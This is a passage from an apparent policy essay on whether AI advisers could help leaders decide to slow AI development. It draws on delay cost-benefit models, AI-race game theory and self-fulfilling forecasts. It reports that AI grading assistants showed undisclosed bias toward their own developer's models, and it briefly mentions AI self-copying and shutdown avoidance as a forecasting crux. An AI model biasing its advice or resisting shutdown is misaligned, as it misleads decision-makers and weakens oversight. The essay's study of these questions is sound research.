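Outsiders have reason to run such tests themselves. Anthropic's own reports on recent Claude models describe them as mostly honest, yet Betley and colleagues found undisclosed bias in the same models. The researchers also think this bias may be hard to remove with ordinary training. Training usually rewards or penalises one answer at a time, and you can't tell from one answer that the model would have said something different about another company.

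Telling an AI to be fair sometimes reduces its bias towards its own developer's models. Betley and colleagues had AI coding assistants grade answers labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's assistant gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as an OpenAI model's, while OpenAI's assistant favoured the OpenAI label on one of two sets of answers. Telling the assistants to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's but not from OpenAI's.

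Goldhaber proposes tests of "epistemic virtue", which would check whether an adviser has good habits of reasoning, such as honesty and calibration. These tests could be useful where nobody knows the right answer. An auditor could check, for instance, whether an adviser requires equally strong evidence for a claim that AI is dangerous and a claim that it is safe. The nuclear experiments suggest that auditors should also repeat each question, shuffle the options and let the adviser reject all of them.

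Developers could also publish rules on whose interests an adviser must serve. Anthropic already publishes a constitution for Claude, which covers how Claude should relate to the company. The constitution didn't prevent the bias towards Anthropic, but published rules give outsiders a standard to test advisers against.

Consulting AI advisers from several developers helps only with biases the advisers don't share, and the narrow range of the models' risk estimates suggests that they have a good deal in common. If the advisers did differ, leaders could choose whichever one suited them. Goldhaber worries that some groups would listen to cautious models while others raced ahead. He suggests giving AI advisers a shared body of knowledge to reason from, with institutions for structured debate to settle their disagreements. But whoever maintained that knowledge could bias all the advisers at once.

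## Would an accurate estimate of the risk favour slowing down?

Even an accurate, unbiased AI adviser might recommend against slowing down. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how far it would reduce the risk and what would be lost by waiting. Models of this choice produce very different results, from stopping at once to accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Informed people also disagree about the size of the risk, by a factor of more than 150 in one study.

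### When a delay is worth its cost

The simplest rule is to delay if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the delay, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the loss if a catastrophe happens and *c* is the cost of the delay. Suppose *L* is 1 and *c* is 0.03, so that the delay costs 3 per cent as much as a catastrophe would. If the delay cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, its expected benefit is 0.10 and it is worth the cost. If it cuts the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, its expected benefit is only 0.01 and it isn't, even though the delay halves the risk in both cases.

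The rule depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, and that reduction can be small even when the risk is large. If safety research could not reduce a 50 per cent risk, waiting would be pointless, although never building the system might be wise.

Forecasters can estimate the two probabilities, but *L* and *c* depend partly on whose lives people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a four-year delay would cause about 3 per cent as many deaths as a catastrophe that killed everyone alive today, which matches the *c* of 0.03 above. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the delay would have to last about 40 years to cause as many deaths.

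Counting future generations raises *L*. Someone who thinks losing them would be nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today would set *L* at 10. Even the fall from 2 to 1 per cent would then be worth 0.10, more than three times the loss from slowing down.

But concern for future generations doesn't always favour delay. While people wait for safer AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could end humanity, and safe superintelligence might have prevented it. If a delay lowered the risk from AI by 1 percentage point but added 2 points of extinction risk from other causes, it would be a mistake however much anyone valued the future. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two risks. Binder was surprised how easily AI risks of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

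Governments have a further reason not to base their policy on the interests of future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that the argument from those interests also implies reducing the risk even when that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democracy can't adopt as policy. They think governments don't need this argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

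### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes people richer by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. In this model, people should keep using the AI as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the multiple is about 6. Since 1 per cent times 6 is less than 10 per cent, people should start using the AI. Life becomes more valuable as they get richer, and they should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

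How soon that happens depends on how much people gain from getting even richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

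Jones made up the 1 per cent figure, and a small change to it reverses the advice. At 2 per cent a year, the risk times 6 is 12 per cent, which is more than the growth rate, so people should never start. An adviser would therefore have to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, and no track record could show that it can.

In a second model, all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept if each doubling of income adds half as much well-being as the previous one.

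| What the AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk with more weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited wealth | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 30.4% | 91.2% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people gain less and less from extra money. The value of extra years of life doesn't diminish in the same way, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk. Greater concern for the future lowers the risk worth taking for wealth, since extinction would destroy more of what people value, but raises the risk worth taking for longer lives, because later generations would live longer too. In a simpler case with a constant number of births and no preference for the present over the future, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

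These figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it. A delay only postpones the longer lives, which is a much smaller loss than giving them up forever. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while people can still lower the risk.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will develop AI anyway and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year was justified in most cases, even without counting future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. A government could accept this result and pay for safety research without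 slowing AI down.

### How long should people wait?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it immediately would give people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

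People could also wait for safety research to lower the risk. Bostrom calculated how long a wait would give people alive today the most expected years of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| By 1% of its level | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
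| By 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have lived if the launch had gone ahead, so a year of waiting also leads to the deaths of 2 per cent of people who would otherwise have lived. The benefit and harm of waiting are nearly equal from the start, so the best wait is only eight months.

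That result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by assuming that one-fortieth of the survivors die each year. The actual rate is lower because most people are fairly young and most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.8 per cent, and putting that into his formula raises the best wait from eight months to nearly 11 years. The rate will rise somewhat as today's population ages, so a more careful calculation would give a slightly shorter wait, but still one of many years.

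Other assumptions matter just as much. In the basic model, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 50 per cent and safety research can't reduce it. If people also value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom says his results don't support any particular policy on their own, and he left the effects on future generations for later work. Including those effects could change the answer completely, since he showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

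His models also lead him to favour moving quickly until a superintelligent system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could probably learn most about the system's safety once they had it to study. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the most reason to hurry. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

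### Does delay make AI safer?

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on this rate. It models a leading AI company from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when AI outdoes top experts at almost all intellectual work. Its main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control.

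A regulator in the model promises that the risk will never exceed roughly 1 per cent a month. It also promises that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival can't catch up. To keep the first promise, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. At Gan's central estimate of research productivity, this would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing power, and the company has 30 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, which is too long to keep both promises.

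If the research is productive enough, the company can start with a period of only safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Its computing power will have grown by then, so it can match that pace with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research. Even at the lowest productivity at which the company can keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get no AI services from the company for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from those services. By the simple rule, cutting the risk from 75 to 8 per cent would justify a loss up to two-thirds as large as the loss from the catastrophe itself.

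The benefit of slowing down comes from what the company does with the extra time. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from that of having a risky model in use. Spreading the same progress over more months doesn't change the danger from building but increases the danger from use, so a slowdown with no extra safety research could raise the total risk.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly afterwards. Work could also move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Any of these might make *p*₁ higher than *p*₀, in which case the delay would be a mistake even if it had no other downside.

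### Low-risk and high-risk views

Some researchers doubt that delay is the best response because they expect AI to change the world more gradually. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative, but expects its effects to depend less on its capabilities than on how fast people and organisations can change. If they are right, people will have more time to notice and respond to problems before these become disasters. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to treating AI like a separate species.

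Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For instance, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack has some protection against the AI models that criminals already use, whereas delaying the next model does nothing about those models. They give no estimate of the risk, but their view suggests that *p*₀ is fairly low and that other measures could reduce it with fewer drawbacks than delay.

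Some economists argue that faster growth could make the world safer. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which people have dangerous technology but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth might get the world through that period sooner.

Other people are much more worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite less extreme estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of human civilisation.

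Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They propose an international halt that might last decades. They accept that people would lose some of AI's benefits, but note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than that and would kill far fewer people.

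Their conclusion doesn't follow from the 10 per cent risk alone. Suppose a halt removed the whole risk, and safe superintelligence would have prevented every death. If we count only people alive today, a halt of up to about 12 years would do more good than harm. To justify a longer halt, its supporters would need to expect a higher risk, expect less from superintelligence, or give weight to future generations. Many of them do at least one of these.

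### Would better analysis produce agreement?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could find out why they disagreed and come closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

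The two groups barely changed their estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, a reason that has little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

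Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

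The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically important intellectual work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

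These differences reflected broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that other species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived. An AI adviser would also have to choose a starting point, and either group could reject its conclusions if it disagreed with that choice.

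People may also disagree about what a forecast's outcome means, even once it is known. In February 2026, members of a later institute panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the institute's ForecastBench test. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many of those who expected this early also argued that it would mean little. AI systems matched the superforecasters' score in July 2026, and people continued to argue about what the result meant.

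However, people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. If a delay removed the whole risk, and superintelligence would have prevented every death, the worried group's 20 per cent would justify waiting about 25 years for the sake of people alive today. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent would justify about two months. Both groups could therefore support a one-month delay for final safety tests. The gap might narrow if the sceptics gave weight to future generations. One sceptic wrote that the right policy was the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

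The groups' estimates were also closer for a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Sceptics who expect the danger to come centuries from now have less reason to slow down today, but they might still want people to keep the ability to slow down.

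### Advice that could go either way

Suppose a government thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, a delay would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and in the other from 2 to 1 per cent. With *L* at 1 and the cost at 0.03, as before, the average benefit is 0.055, so the government should delay, for an expected net gain of 0.025. If an accurate adviser could tell it which situation it was in, it would delay only in the first and gain 0.035 on average. The extra 0.01 comes entirely from the cases in which the adviser recommends going ahead, because without the advice the government would delay in both situations.

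The advice is worth the full 0.035 to a government that would otherwise go ahead, and all of that value comes from the cases in which the adviser recommends delay. If the government cannot stop, even perfect advice is worth nothing to it. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He would launch early if a system kept passing its tests and wait if it kept failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

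Carlsmith uses the phrase "building the brakes" for creating the option to stop. He argues that if people accept that humanity can survive some realistic situations only by slowing down, but still oppose slowing down, they are in effect planning for humanity to die in those situations. But he accepts that new evidence could count against the available kinds of restraint even if a significant risk of misalignment remains.

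The ability to slow AI down has drawbacks even if nobody uses it. Inspectors need paying, and Carlsmith worries that international controls could concentrate power. In the example, a government that couldn't otherwise stop should accept losses of up to 0.025 for the ability to delay, or up to 0.035 if it also gets accurate advice on when to use it.

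## Could a clearer view speed up the race instead?

A clearer view of AI could also make leaders hurry. An adviser that can estimate how dangerous AI is can probably also estimate how much the winner stands to gain and how close rivals are. Models of technology races suggest that competitors usually become more cautious when they learn about the danger, but often become less cautious when they learn how much they could gain. Learning about rivals' progress can have either effect, depending largely on how much luck affects who wins.

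### Four things an adviser may reveal

Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser about a race with a foreign rival to build superintelligence. The adviser says that the first country to build it will gain a lasting military advantage, and that the rival is only two months behind. It also puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and says the rival would probably accept a joint slowdown. All four findings could be accurate, but the first two are reasons to speed up and the last two are reasons to slow down.

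| What leaders learn about | Speeds up the race if | Slows it down if |
|---|---|---|
| The value of advanced AI | The winner gains far more than the runner-up | The runner-up shares most of the benefits |
| Rivals' progress | Rivals are close and a small lead decides the race | Rivals are far apart, or luck matters a lot |
| The danger | The warning also reveals that someone is ahead | Everyone shares the danger and knows it |
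| Others' willingness to cooperate | Others seem unwilling, or easy to exploit | Others seem willing, and nobody gains by cheating |

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that teams racing to build AI could be safer if they knew less. In their model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

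score = capability − safety level

If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

The table shows what two teams do when each makes its best response to the other. The risk figures come from applying the paper's formulas to two sets of numbers.

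| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if enmity = 1, µ = 2 | Risk of disaster if enmity = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (2 × enmity) | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | own capability / (1 + enmity) | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | lead / enmity (for the team ahead) | 42% | 42% |

When teams know nothing, a team gains nothing by lowering its safety. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, lowering safety from 1 to 0.9 raises a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it also adds a 10 per cent risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

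A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because it expects to lose otherwise. If both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In a quarter of races the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions, but in the rest the chance of disaster averages 56 per cent.

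Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In their model, an adviser could therefore raise the risk just by telling a company how good its own research programme was.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revised the model because the better performer doesn't always win a real race. They added luck:

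chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how much winning depends on being ahead rather than on chance. If a state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

In the paper's main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. If luck plays no part, the risk is about 49 per cent whether states know both capabilities or only their own. If luck does play a part, knowing both is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. Below that, it is more dangerous for states to know only their own, unless *m* is so low that no state takes risks.

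This happens because states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its own delayed satellite project new priority and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy did harm in the 1950s, when the United States overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force and built up its own in response. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

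Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude in a plain-language summary of their paper that openness about capabilities seems to help in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. In the paper, they expect races to become more decisive towards the end. If that is true of AI, advisers may become good at judging rivals' progress just when that knowledge is most likely to cause harm. Recursive self-improvement could make the problem worse by turning a small lead into a large one.

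Other assumptions produce different results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are very hostile, the most dangerous state is a capable one that is somewhat behind, because it can win only by skimping on safety. The risk falls if it catches up, so a leader who learned that it had would have less to fear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader would respond to the same news by cutting its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

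Companies don't see all of one another's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that see their rivals' internal capabilities only after a delay. Forethought has proposed tools for analysing public information that could shorten this delay, for instance by helping rivals infer from a company's job adverts and chip purchases that it has trained a much larger model.

### What the winner gains and what everyone risks

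Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the prize against the danger. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, concerns AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build the AI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c*, the cost of the added danger. A country gains by accelerating alone if

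(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side is 12. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 60 each, instead of the 70 each they would get at the baseline pace. If *c* is 15, neither gains by accelerating alone, so a joint slowdown can last.

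A forecast that raised both countries' estimate of *c* from 10 to 15 could therefore make restraint possible, but one that raised *A* from 100 to 130 would make acceleration worthwhile again. News that AI is more valuable than expected strengthens the incentive to race only if it widens the gap between first and second place. If *A* and *B* both rise by 30, the incentive stays the same.

Even when *c* is large, a country should still accelerate if it is sure its rival will. The rival's acceleration already creates the danger, so accelerating too adds none and improves the country's chance of winning. With *c* at 15, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure its rival will do the same.

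Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have an incentive to accelerate until they have common knowledge of the risks and can coordinate on that basis. Countries would also need ways to verify that each was keeping its promises. The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and benefits, which may not be true if only one has a good adviser. Suppose one country learns that *c* is 15 and the other still believes it is 10. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, so the first still does better by accelerating too, even with accurate information about the danger.

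A forecast that the AI is about to arrive could also end restraint that had been working. In a version of the model where countries choose repeatedly, restraint is easier to sustain if the AI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that the baseline pace also leaves countries better off in the meantime.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about danger. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and find that each state has a selfish reason to pause if both think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough. A pause is hardest to sustain when the two states are nearly level in the race.

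They also find that moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause sensible in more situations, because neither state knows whether a sprint would succeed. When states are confident about what it takes, the leader becomes sure it can win and the laggard becomes desperate. An adviser that removed the uncertainty could therefore speed up the race without saying anything false. In some cases the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing, so news that the leader has slowed down could encourage the laggard.

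A state that cares only about its relative power would ignore warnings about losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes such a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so any pause the opponent doesn't match makes the state less secure. The formula leaves out the danger of losing control, so a better estimate of that danger couldn't change the state's choice. Few leaders are likely to be that single-minded, but an adviser would have less effect on those who come close.

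### Warnings that reveal progress

Competitors can also learn from a safety warning that another developer is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the software, but competitors also learned from the announcement that it had built a model with this ability. OpenAI's chief executive called the way Anthropic presented the model "fear-based marketing".

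*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders prepare. It also gives a rival a reason to be cautious, because the danger is real, and a reason to hurry, because dangerous results are more common in advanced laboratories and the warning therefore suggests that the publisher is advanced. An advanced laboratory loses more if a rival speeds up, so it publishes less often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress.

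Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if the laboratory is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory published a warning, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories would then often keep quiet, and the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up only some of the time. For example, suppose publishing is worth 2 to a laboratory before expenses, and when the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other loses 1. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings.

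Paying laboratories to publish would produce more warnings but also more racing. In the example, a reward that raised the value of publishing from 2 to 3 would make the rival speed up after three-quarters of warnings. However, if a laboratory publishes only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, because it would keep quiet if it expected the extra racing to do more harm than the defenders could prevent. Outside rewards can lead it to publish even when it expects that harm.

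Ding notes that whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule can't be determined from public records. But OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That episode involved no safety warning, so it shows only that a laboratory may respond quickly to news of a rival's progress. A voluntary slowdown could have the same effect, because a company that delays a model whose abilities look dangerous also reveals to its competitors that it has such a model.

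### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

In July 2026 Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1 per cent and Preseen's at 2.2 per cent. Alexander's movement had recently put its money and energy into achieving such a treaty.

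He set the forecasts aside because he thought AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. Both reasons are fair, since most of the evidence for AI forecasters' skill comes from short-term questions. But Alexander admitted it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview. The same doubts would have applied if they had given the treaty a 60 per cent chance, but he might then have been less likely to raise them.

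A low forecast can discourage the work that would prove it wrong. Suppose few officials would work on inspections or draft terms if they thought a treaty had a 1 per cent chance, and its chance would then be 1 per cent. If they thought it had a 30 per cent chance, enough of them would do the work to make it 30 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate if people believed it, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the more hopeful one.

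An adviser could avoid this by forecasting the chance of a treaty at several levels of effort. That would also be more useful to donors, because a small chance can be worth raising, and a forecast of 1 per cent doesn't prove that the effort is wasted. As an invented example, suppose a campaign would raise the chance from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and a treaty would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving about 4 million of the people alive today.

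Predictions that a rival will race can also be self-fulfilling. A US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to race to human-level AI. Mateusz warned in a 2025 piece for the research group Convergence Analysis that following this advice might start the race the commission thought it was responding to. The journalist Garrison Lovely had pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build such AI to gain a decisive advantage. An AI adviser trained on reports like the commission's could repeat the prediction to the US and Chinese governments.

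### Tools for planning and winning

People can use a good forecaster for much more than judging safety. A start-up founder told Alexander that the start-up's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander expects that if AI forecasters keep improving, businesses will ask them how much a new product would earn. An AI company could also ask which line of research would help it catch up fastest, or how long its investors would put up with losses.

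Forethought calls its proposed forecasting and analysis tools "double-edged swords". People could use them to plan schemes that benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. If the tools work better with more computing power, the richest organisations could buy the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others.

Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. When many people have similar analyses, it is harder to mislead them or profit from their ignorance. But Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, partly because the tools may need a lot of computing power. AI companies have plenty, so the organisations already in the race may benefit before the public does.

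Developers could try to limit the harm by building advisers that forecast dangers but refuse to estimate rivals' progress. Users could easily get around this by asking about chip purchases or release dates instead. It may also be difficult to keep an adviser silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a defender does worse with an informed AI's help than without it. The defender could avoid the loss if the AI committed in advance to giving no information. Otherwise, nobody would believe it would stay silent, because once it had information it would have a reason to share it.

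### Does AI have to be an arms race?

The researcher Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that AI might not be an arms race. In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, believing they can do it more safely than someone else who might sprint too.

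Grace lists several things that determine whether rushing makes sense, including how much safety going slower adds, how bad it is to come second and how others will respond. A good AI adviser could help assess all of these. In a 2026 post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace adds that speed isn't necessarily in people's interest just because many of them are building AI fast. If Grace is right, some competitors may be making a mistake that better advice could correct.

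*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) estimates how high the risk must be for Grace's argument to work. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent. Above the limit, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, so the race is a stag hunt. Most current AI models estimate the risk at about 10 per cent, so AI advisers with similar estimates would often tell leaders that the risk was near or above the limit.

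But the limit depends on what leaders want. As a commenter on the post suggested, a leader who hoped to live almost forever with the help of superintelligence might accept more risk.

Accurate intelligence might also calm exaggerated fears. In early 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mostly interested in specific uses of AI and had not clearly said whether it would seek AI powerful enough to dominate the world. He also doubts that the United States could turn a lead in AI into lasting control over China, since it failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. If American leaders accepted both points, they would fear China less and expect to gain less from winning the race. Good evidence that the United States was not seeking to dominate China might likewise reassure Chinese leaders.

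But the facts will not always be reassuring. Roussel and colleagues report that the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An American official could reasonably find this worrying, even though the plan is a company's and not a government's. Better intelligence would calm a government that had overestimated its rival's progress, but it would alarm one that thought its rival was two years behind when the real gap was two months.

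## Can rivals use a shared AI assessment to hold each other back?

Two rivals can each learn that racing is dangerous and still race, because neither knows what the other has learned. An AI assessment that both trusted could remove that doubt, but it would lead to restraint only if the danger was large enough, and each side would still need to check what the other was doing. International panels of scientists already publish shared assessments of AI risk, but the American government has endorsed neither of the two main ones.

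### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

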